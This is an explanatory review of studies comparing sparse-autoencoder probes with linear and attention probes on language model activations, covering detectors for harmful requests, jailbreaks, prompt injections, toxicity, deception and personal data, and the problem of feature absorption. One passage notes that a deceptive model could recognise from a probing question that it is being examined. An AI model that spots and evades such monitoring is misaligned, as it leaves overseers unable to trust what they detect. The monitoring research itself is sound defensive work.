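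The training set combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful prompts included one of four jailbreaks, and other harmful text appeared inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar set used other sources for both classes, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and added two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that did not appear in training. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the researchers used the weaker ones for training to make the test harder. The data had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts from the same sources and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts.

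The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using the best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the SAE probe classified new prompts from the training sources almost perfectly. But its performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the unfamiliar prompts, whereas Smith and colleagues had predicted that it would drop less with a good SAE.

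They first suspected that the SAE had been trained on the wrong kind of text. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on activations from general web-style text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. The team continued training them on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Neither resetting some of the features before the extra training nor adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data made a clear difference.

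The linear probe may also have benefited from the SAE. Before the final experiments, Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features that best separated the two classes and found formatting differences between the data sources, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned some of the formatting and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The comparison therefore understates how useful the SAE was to the project, although the team thinks it could probably have found the problems another way, given more time.

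The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probe could hardly have beaten it. The result is good evidence that SAE features were unnecessary for this task and made the classifier less reliable, but weaker evidence about tasks where linear probes fail. The unfamiliar prompts also came from different sources than the training prompts and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, so the overall score does not show which of these changes hurt the SAE probe.

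### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The DeepMind interpretability team published these results in March 2025 and announced at the same time that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and had hoped that a good one would make it possible to do something that was hard without it. Detecting harmful intent seemed a fair test because the outcome can be measured, people outside interpretability care about it, and the team thought SAEs had an advantage there.

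Smith and colleagues call the probing result disheartening, but say it was not enough on its own to change their direction. Besides Kantamneni and colleagues' study, they cite work from the same period in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. When SAEs did succeed in a proper comparison, the task mostly involved simple concepts in unusual settings, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, finding tasks where they win should not be so hard.

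Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in datasets, and said they could imagine returning to SAE research if there was significant progress on some of the main defects. They recommended that others study those defects instead of continuing to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, and several members of the team were among its authors.

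The team had not expected linear probes to do so well on a concept as complicated as harmful intent, and suggested that developers could already use them for monitoring that requires little compute.

### Unanswerable questions in new domains

Heindrich and colleagues chose a concept that takes different forms in different settings. They trained probes to tell whether a question is answerable, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard dataset in which each question comes with a passage of text. An unanswerable question asks for something that the passage does not contain. They then tested the probes on four other datasets:

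| Dataset | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | 484 | The short passage lacks the requested detail, such as where an arrest took place |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | The passage does not settle a yes-or-no question |
| Equations | 2,000 | The calculation includes a letter with no given value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of an invented person instead of a well-known actor |

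The meaning of "answerable" changes across these datasets. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. The celebrity passages never give anyone's age, so those questions are answerable only if the model already knows about the person. A probe that detects whether the passage contains the answer could therefore work perfectly on SQuAD and still fail on the celebrity dataset.

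Heindrich and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope SAEs of 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. They searched each SAE for the features that best predicted the SQuAD labels at the last token, then built a probe from each feature by fitting a scale and a constant. In their main results, they read a feature's value before the activation function sets low values to zero. At that stage the value is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, just like a linear probe's score, so they were comparing a direction fitted to the labels with the best of 131,000 directions that an SAE had learned without labels. Reading the values after the activation function left fewer useful features but gave similar results overall.

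On new SQuAD questions, the linear probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 at layer 31 and the best SAE features about 0.8. Outside SQuAD, neither method was consistently better. On equations, the linear probe and several SAE features did well. On IDK, which resembles SQuAD most closely, a few of the top features matched the linear probe. The features did badly on BoolQ. On celebrities, the linear probe did badly, while a few features did fairly well. Both methods generally did worse at layer 20.

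The linear probe's results also depended on its SQuAD training examples. Heindrich and colleagues trained it ten times on different random samples and got very similar directions, but their accuracy on the new datasets varied widely. Rewording the instructions around SQuAD questions in five ways had little effect on either method, much less than changing the domain.

Part of this variation may come from their metric. They measured accuracy with a threshold fitted on SQuAD, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team used AUROC, which does not change if all the scores rise or fall by the same amount. A new threshold might therefore fix some of the failures on BoolQ or celebrities, but a user with no labelled examples from the new domain would have no easy way to set one.

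The dictionary did contain better features for the new datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched with labels from each dataset separately, they found a feature with accuracy above 0.8 for every one. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those the search on SQuAD had selected. The researchers think this shows that SAEs have potential and that the usual way of choosing features fails. But someone who has labels from the new domain can also train a new linear probe on them. A feature that works only on celebrities may detect famous names rather than answerability in general.

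The researchers also tested groups of up to five features, which they built by repeatedly taking the 50 best groups so far and trying to add each of the 500 best single features. Larger groups were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the new datasets they did not beat the best single feature, and some did worse. The best single feature is a demanding comparison, because finding it requires the results on the new data. Still, if several features had captured complementary parts of a general concept, combining them should have helped more than it did.

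The training data mattered as much as the method. Training on BoolQ instead made transfer considerably worse in most cases. The unanswerable questions in that dataset were made by pairing a question with the passage from a similar example, so the training data contained only one kind of unanswerable question.

### What the three tests have in common

The three studies use "out-of-distribution" for quite different changes:

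| Study | Change from training to test | SAE probe in this test | Result on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Translation, altered names, harder versions of the same task | One probe on a 131,000-feature SAE | Linear probe generally better |
| Smith and colleagues | New sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks together | Single features and groups of 2 to 50 | Linear probe better, with an AUROC of 0.999 |
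| Heindrich and colleagues | New domains in which the concept takes other forms | Single features and groups of up to 5 | Both varied widely |

The mixed result on answerability is consistent with the other two results. In the first two studies, the linear probes had to recognise roughly the same thing in a new form. In the third, a direction that exactly captures answerability in SQuAD may be the wrong one for questions about celebrities, so fitting the training data better helps less. A single SAE feature can then outperform the probe on a new dataset because it happens to suit that dataset.

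Together, the studies cover only 13 shifted test sets, all with Gemma 2 models and SAEs based on Gemma Scope. A defect in how Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs could therefore have affected all three studies. The first two studies also share authors, including Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat their test of shifted inputs on Llama. Heindrich and colleagues tried some SAEs for Llama 3 but found no feature that detected answerability well enough even on SQuAD.

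Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, and its 9-billion-parameter version is small and weak by the standards of late 2026. Newer SAEs might do better, but the trend up to 2025 gave little reason to expect it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Probes using newer designs performed slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between SAEs.

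### A larger test on 17 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the methods on many more unfamiliar datasets and on newer models. The task was to separate ordinary prompts from malicious ones, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email). Fomin used 17 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, training each probe on 16 datasets and testing it on the one left out, until every dataset had been used as the test.

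On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. On the left-out datasets, with all the predictions pooled, this fell to 0.912. The SAE probe scored 0.838 there. Other models gave different results:

| Model | Measure on left-out datasets | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
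| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On the smaller Llama, the two methods were more evenly matched than they appear from the overall scores. The linear probe used layer 31, and the SAE probe used layer 27, the deepest layer with an available SAE. A linear probe at layer 27 was 82.3% accurate, so the choice of layer does not explain the gap. At that layer, the SAE probe was more accurate on seven of the 17 datasets. Two datasets, both made up largely of prompt injections hidden in emails and other documents, account for about nine-tenths of the average gap. On the larger of the two, the linear probe was 59.9% accurate and the SAE probe 26.1%.

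The SAE probe could also do much better than the linear probe on a single dataset. On Llama-3.3-70B at layer 50, the SAE probe detected every attack in a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents that use tools, while the linear probe detected 28.7%. But on the smaller Llama, both methods detected nearly all of these attacks, so the SAE probe's advantage may be specific to one model and layer.

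The clearest overall win for an SAE probe in these tests was on Gemma-3-27B, with an SAE from Gemma Scope 2. The probe won on accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The linear probe's accuracy was more than 13 points lower on Gemma than on the smaller Llama, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.920. It therefore ranked prompts well, and much of its low accuracy probably came from a threshold that did not suit the new data. The threshold may have suited the SAE probe better without that probe ranking prompts any better. That would still matter to someone who has to set a threshold in advance, but it is weaker evidence that SAE features captured the concept better.

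Fomin's experiment does not directly test the argument for using a few features, because its SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the SAE's whole code. That probe had up to 131,072 weights, which made it more flexible than a linear probe on the smaller Llama's 4,096-number activations. A small neural network trained on the raw activations, also more flexible than the linear probe, had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the SAE probe's. The extra flexibility may be part of why the SAE probe did worse than the linear probe on that model, and a k-sparse probe might have done better or worse.

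*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also compared the two methods, using probes that predict an AI agent's decisions about using tools. It tested them on two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, one of which is the model where Fomin's SAE probe won. In a preliminary test on held-out agent data, linear probes beat SAE probes on every reported measure of prediction for both models. The researchers still kept SAE probes in their monitoring system, because a person can inspect the features behind a warning.

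## When have learned features matched or beaten trained probes?

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 found that probes on SAE features could match or beat probes on raw activations. They covered prompts about bioweapons, content restricted by OpenAI's moderation rules, toxic text in several languages, and personal data in messages to a company's AI agent. Only the study of personal data compared its SAE probes with carefully tuned attention probes. In the others, the probe on raw activations used only the last token or pooled tokens in a way that works badly on raw activations.

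### Prompts about bioweapons

The earliest result comes from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using either raw activations or SAE features from a model's middle layer. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one they call "human".

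With max pooling, SAE features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. Their advantage was clearest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original versions. The raw probe also classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently depending on whether it was written in standard spelling or text-message shorthand. The SAE probe correctly classified both versions as harmless.

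But the SAE had learned from text that was 90% biology data, and the raw probe could not use that unlabelled text. Someone with plenty of unlabelled text in the right domain could get the same benefit, but a general-purpose SAE might not provide it. On the "human" set, the extra biology data did not help, and raw activations slightly outperformed features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This result matters at least as much as the one on translations, because a detector in use has to work on what people write.

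The features were more clearly useful for finding a flaw in the data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature counted strongly towards "harmless" and responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. When they added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe both classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The suffixes they chose by inspecting the raw activations were mostly polite thanks and had much less effect. Both probes had therefore learned the same spurious cue, but the SAE features made it easier for a person to find.

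The team presented all of this as preliminary, comparable to results shared in a few minutes at a lab meeting, and said raw activations might be better where accuracy matters most.

### Why the maximum suits features

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's result depended on pooling. Bricken and colleagues had taken the largest value over the prompt for each SAE feature and for each dimension of the raw activations, a form of pooling that suits only the features.

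Taking the maximum of each activation dimension across a text's tokens can discard information that an SAE feature captures. Suppose each token's activation has two numbers, and the concept is present when the first is much larger than the second. A text with token activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) contains the concept at its first token, while a text with (3, 3) and (0, 0) never contains it. Taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no classifier that receives only these maximums can tell them apart. An SAE feature that computes the first number minus the second, with negative results set to zero, has a maximum of 3 for the first text and 0 for the second.

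Taking the maximum of each raw activation dimension across tokens combines values from different tokens into a vector that the model may never have computed. The maximum of an SAE feature keeps that feature's meaning, so a probe can add up the maxima of several features even when they respond to different parts of a prompt, such as a pathogen at the start and a method of spreading it at the end.

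A raw probe can pool well too if it first computes a score at each token and then combines the scores. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with attention:

s = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ)

αₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σᵤ e^(q·xᵤ)

Here v scores the activation xₜ at each token t, and q sets that token's weight. If three tokens have v·x scores of −1, 4 and −1, and q·x values of 0, 3 and 0, the middle token gets a weight of 0.91. The text's score is then 3.55. Using only the last token would give −1, and a plain average would give 0.67.

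The comparison covered a random sample of 60 datasets, with 128 features in each SAE probe. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on which tokens each method could use:

| SAE probes use | Ordinary probes use | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

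In the last row, validation scores determined which version of each method to use. The three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, so they may be based on fewer datasets than the sample of 60.

On one set of headlines, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.987, while the max-pooled SAE probe and the attention probe both reached 1.000. The SAE probe beat the last-token probe there because it used the whole text. On a test of physical common sense, the attention probe scored 0.903, the last-token probe 0.885 and the max-pooled SAE probe 0.790.

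### Asking the model a question before probing

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI obtained better results for SAE probes on a much larger model, GPT-4o. They trained detectors for harassment and violence on 2,610 passages labelled by experts. They also tested whether probes could recognise the model's wrong answers to factual questions and distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. Their SAE had about 512,000 features and was trained further on chat data, but not on data for these tasks.

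On familiar data, max-pooled SAE probes generally outperformed linear probes that used only the last token. The exception was film reviews with few training examples, where most of the signal was probably at the last token. SAE probes that used only the last token did better there, so the pooling caused the problem, not the features.

Max pooling improved SAE probes but made raw probes worse, as in the two-number example. SAE probes worked equally well when Tillman and Mossing took the maxima before applying the activation function, while each feature's value was still a linear score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking the maximum along useful directions rather than from the sparse code.

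They also tested a method they call prompted probing, which needs no dictionary. They add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and run the model up to the point where it would answer. They then train an ordinary linear probe on the last token's activation. The question leads the model to combine the relevant evidence at that token, so the probe needs no separate pooling step.

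Prompted probing worked best when there were few labelled examples. With many examples, it was about as good as max-pooled SAE probing, and combining the two added little. With enough training data, both methods also beat asking GPT-4o for a yes or no, especially at detecting its own wrong answers.

Tillman and Mossing tested two shifts on the harassment and violence data: from English to other languages, and from single messages to longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar text than last-token probes with the same score on familiar text. Prompted probes matched or beat last-token probes in all four. SAE probes did worse mainly when the language changed, the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated prompts, although OpenAI's SAE had no extra training on text about the tasks.

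Prompted probing takes more computation because the model has to process the passage again with a question. But if the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for several questions. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when this extra computation is impractical and training an SAE beforehand is feasible. They did not test attention probes, which need neither an extra question nor an SAE. They also warn that a deceptive model could detect from the question that it is being examined, which a probe on its ordinary activations would not reveal.

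### Toxic text in several languages

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer advantage for SAE features. The team used three versions of Gemma 2 to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the 1s and 0s for all the features. The classifier's input therefore shows which features were active somewhere in the text, but not how strongly.

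In tests on toxic text with different amounts of training data, this method had an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90. A probe on the last token's raw activation scored 0.80 to 0.85, and a small group of SAE features, chosen by the difference in their averages, scored 0.75 to 0.80. An SAE classifier trained on English and tested on other languages had an F1 score 15–20% lower than one trained on the test language. Translating the texts into English first was no better than training on the original language.

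The advantage was less consistent across languages. In another comparison, the full set of features had the highest peak scores but varied most, while small groups of features averaged higher. Someone who needs a detector to work in every language might therefore prefer a small group, even though it did worst in the tests of training size.

Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they converted their own max-pooled features to zeros and ones, so that step probably does not explain why the two studies disagree. A more likely reason is that the toxicity study used a weaker raw probe, which saw only the last token while the SAE classifier used all the tokens. In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the choice of baseline matters, but say it may not explain the whole difference.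 The two studies also used different data and numbers of features, so a proper test would have to match these too.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, detects toxic text with a simple rule based on SAE features. It selects a few features that are active in many more toxic texts than clean ones, then labels a new text toxic if any of them is active at any token. The rule has no trained weights, yet its F1 score was above 0.90 on English text at the best layer. With a tenth of the labelled data, about 400 examples per language, it kept about 99% of its performance.

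Features chosen on English text transferred well to Russian and French but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The Qwen team did not compare the rule with a trained probe, so the result shows that a few features can be enough for a usable detector, but not that they work better than a probe.

### Grammar examples with wrong labels

In one experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, a single SAE feature outperformed both a larger SAE probe and logistic regression on CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was also active on sentences labelled grammatical. Many of those labels looked wrong. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

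To get better labels, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority answer, which differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them. They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 features, and the single feature. All three had about the same overall accuracy on held-out sentences with the new labels. On just the sentences whose original labels appeared wrong, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst by a considerable margin.

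One explanation is that the labeling mistakes in CoLA follow a pattern. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to repeat that pattern, while a classifier that uses a single feature is much less able to. This suggests that a very restricted classifier can help when annotators make consistent mistakes.

But this comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels less closely. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. The single feature also had no better overall accuracy, so it must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a gain of 15 percentage points on the mislabelled sentences would mean a loss of at least 5 points on the rest.

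The new labels also contain errors. The language models rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical. Logistic regression also identified many of the truly mislabelled sentences, so finding them did not require an SAE. The CoLA result is a reason to try a very small classifier when the labels have consistent errors. It is only weak evidence that SAE features handle noisy labels better in general, especially since they did not do so on average when the errors were random.

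### Using labels to shape the dictionary

An ordinary SAE may lack a good feature for the concept that someone wants to detect, so some newer methods use labels while training the SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, start with an existing SAE and train it further with three goals:

L = reconstruction error + λ · (number of active features) + β · (classification error)

The classification error is the cross-entropy loss of a linear probe on the SAE's features. The larger β is, the more training favours features that separate the labelled classes. With β = 0, training uses the same texts without their labels.

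They trained separate versions for toxicity and for sentiment, each on 100,000 labelled examples. Their published summary gives these AUROCs:

| Task | Model and layer | Original SAE | ProbeSAE | Linear probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
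| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 |

ProbeSAE improved on the original SAE in all five cases and beat the linear probe in four, though by 0.004 or less in two of them. The improvement on Llama was large, so the original SAE was probably missing or splitting up much of the information needed to predict the labels.

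The two larger wins over a linear probe, both on Gemma, are harder to interpret because ProbeSAE trains the encoder as well as the final classifier, so it can learn a nonlinear rule from the labels. A small neural network trained on the same raw activations would be a closer comparison. The five cases are only some of the 16 combinations of model, task and layer that Malandri and colleagues trained, and all five use test data from the same source as the training data. Adding labels could make transfer worse, because the classification term rewards features that represent any spurious cue that separates the training classes.

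Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) also train an SAE and a classifier together. Their system, ClassifSAE, penalises features for being active on too many texts. They mainly compare it with other ways of extracting understandable concepts, which makes sense if the aim is to explain a classifier's decisions. People can reuse an ordinary SAE's dictionary for new concepts without retraining it, an advantage that methods like these give up.

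### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agent

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. Privacy concerns ruled out training on real messages, so the detector had to learn from synthetic examples and then work on real messages in English and Japanese.

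In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire compared several detectors that classified every token using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probe fed 32,768 features into a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The main probe on raw activations used boosted decision trees, which had worked best on that input. Goodfire also tried several attention probe designs on both kinds of input, with an extensive search over training settings.

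The SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than any other probe, including the attention probes. Its performance also fell less than theirs between synthetic and real data, and Rakuten put it into use. In Goodfire's tests, the SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when it asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. The probe cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models that performed about as well.

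The move from synthetic to real text explains only part of the result, because language also seems to matter. Even on synthetic data from the training source, SAE probes outperformed raw probes in Japanese and mixed-language text, but not in English. Meta does not list Japanese among the languages Llama-3.1-8B supports, and Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese web text. As with Anthropic's biology data, that unlabelled text may have helped the SAE learn useful features that a probe could not easily find from the labelled examples.

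This explanation is uncertain because Goodfire used a different version of Llama and a different SAE for the Japanese-only test. A comparison on real messages in English alone would help separate the effect of language from that of synthetic training data.

Goodfire suggests two other reasons for the advantage. The first is that its dictionary was smaller relative to the model's activations than those in most earlier studies, which might make it less likely to split a concept into many narrow features. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to SAE probes in their tests. The second is that the task required a label for each token instead of one for the whole text, so pooling over a long text cannot explain the advantage as it did in other studies.

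The type of classifier may explain some of the gap. A decision tree usually splits the data on one number at a time, which works well if each number represents something meaningful. This favors SAE features over raw activations, as taking the maximum of each number does. In Anthropic's bioweapons tests, too, decision trees worked better on features than on raw activations. Goodfire's tests with wrong labels mostly used random forests for both methods, so the SAE probes' better results there may also partly reflect this advantage. But attention probes do not split on individual numbers, and they still did worse than the SAE probe on real messages.

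Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to detect personal data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when finding at least half of an item counted as a success. A company that needs only one detector may have little reason to use an SAE probe. The probe makes more sense if the company expects to add many detectors, because they can all share the same Llama activations and SAE.

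### When the advantage survived a strong baseline

Among the four favourable studies, only Goodfire's result on personal data shows SAE probes beating well-tuned attention probes on unfamiliar text. It combined a token-level task, synthetic training data, and an SAE trained on text in a language that the underlying model does not officially support. Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so it is unclear which of them an SAE probe needs. The most plausible factor it shares with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, where the raw probe was weaker, is that the SAE had been trained on relevant unlabelled text. But extra training on relevant text does not guarantee a win, since it closed only about half the gap in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

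SAE probes may also be worth trying when there are very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on between 1 and 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. Attention probes had a lower AUROC with these unbalanced classes, so they are not always the strongest alternative. When they used a language model to write more spam, linear probes stopped improving once the spam set was ten or twenty times its original size, while SAE probes kept improving. This advantage appeared on emails from the same source, but adding that much synthetic spam did not reliably help on text messages.

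In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, SAE probes sometimes still beat attention pooling. Some of these wins may also be real advantages, but they are hard to predict from the training data. Checking whether an SAE probe is better than an attention probe on a new source of text would therefore require some labelled examples from that source.

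## Why do learned features miss concepts on unfamiliar inputs?

In the "living room" test, which moved from English sentences to French ones, Kantamneni and colleagues traced the SAE probe's failure to its best feature. A language model described this feature as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on new English sentences but 0.64 on French ones.

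To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured how strongly each version activated the feature. The English phrase activated it most and the French one did not activate it at all, so the feature was much narrower than its description. Some of the French sentences must still activate it, because a feature that never activated would give every sentence the same score and an AUROC of 0.5. It is unclear what in those sentences activates the feature.

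More English training data would not have revealed the problem, because in English the phrase and the concept nearly always occur together. A linear probe trained on English can have the same weakness, even though its direction doesn't have to come from a dictionary.

### Removing suspected cues

Kantamneni and colleagues had first suspected spurious cues, which led to the pruning test described earlier. These are four of the eight features in the "living room" probe, with the relevance rank that a language model gave each:

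| Description, shortened | Relevance rank | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature for technical terms looks like a cue, since it predicts the label well in English but slightly worse than chance in French. But none of the eight features scored above 0.65 in French, so using any one of them alone would not have fixed the probe. The feature ranked last did best, and the researchers suggest that its description may be poor or that the French test set contains a cue of its own.

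The two gains from keeping only the top-ranked feature, 0.024 and 0.052, were on "living room" and a test of logical entailment. The third task was to identify politicians among historical figures. The first version of the paper states that AUROC on this task "increases by 0.077", but it cites this as evidence that the task needs all eight features, and its appendix lists the task as one where pruning failed. AUROC therefore presumably fell by 0.077, which would make the average change over the three tasks about zero. For "living room", a gap of 0.35 between English and French remained after pruning, so cues explain little of that failure.

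Cues may matter more for other concepts. On four of the 113 datasets, three of them about news topics, the same feature had an AUROC of at least 0.988. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues think it was tracking text length. A detector built on it would presumably fail on a source where length no longer predicts the topic. A linear probe could also learn to use length.

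### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often contain several narrow features in place of a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, separate features for commas, periods and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation marks. An SAE probe can still detect punctuation by using all the narrow features, but only if the labelled examples include each kind of mark. If the training texts contain no question marks, nothing in them leads the probe to select the question mark feature.

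In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first described feature absorption, a related problem that is harder to notice. The general feature still exists, but it does not fire on some examples because a more specific feature fires instead. In one SAE for the small model Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

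The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction p and the word "short" as a direction c, at right angles to p and of the same length. The activation for "snake" is then p, leaving aside everything else about the word, and the activation for "short" is p + c. Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

| Word | Activation | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
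|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | p | S feature (p) | S feature (p) |
| "short" | p + c | S feature (p) and "short" feature (c) | "short" feature (p + c) |

The second dictionary needs only one active feature for "short", so it has a lower training loss. Its encoder can keep the S feature inactive on that word with the weights p − c, which give 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" if both directions have length 1. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, only the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss is directly connected to the model's behaviour. A dictionary can therefore improve on the sparsity term while moving further from the concepts the model uses.

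A linear probe with weights p gives both words the same score, even if its training data never included "short". An SAE probe needs labelled examples of "short" to learn that the second feature also indicates the concept. This could make absorption much more harmful after a shift. If the general feature fails to fire on 2% of positive examples in the training source and 40% in a new source, the recall of a detector that relies on it falls from 98% to 60%. Chanin and colleagues did not test this kind of shift, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

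The researchers did show that the information moves to the specific feature. Its direction is only slightly similar to that of a linear probe for S, about a fifth as similar as the main S feature's. But on "short" it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the rebuilt activation. Setting the feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S direction from the feature.

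Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and no SAE's features matched logistic regression at identifying first letters. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and changing the size or sparsity reduced it but did not remove it. They also produced absorption using synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned the same pattern as in the S example.

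Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that absorption can instead be an overlap between the model's own concepts, which differ slightly from human ones. Much of their evidence comes from image data, but they also repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The feature they matched to a letter closely fit that letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it may represent something like "B near the start". About half the tokens that activate an absorbing feature do not begin with the relevant letter.

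On this view, the S feature represents a concept close to "starts with S", rather than being a damaged version of it. Either way, someone using it to detect "starts with S" has the same problem, and ordinary testing may not reveal it. A simple rule describing the B feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

### Dictionaries that keep general features

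Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it, and training adds up their errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

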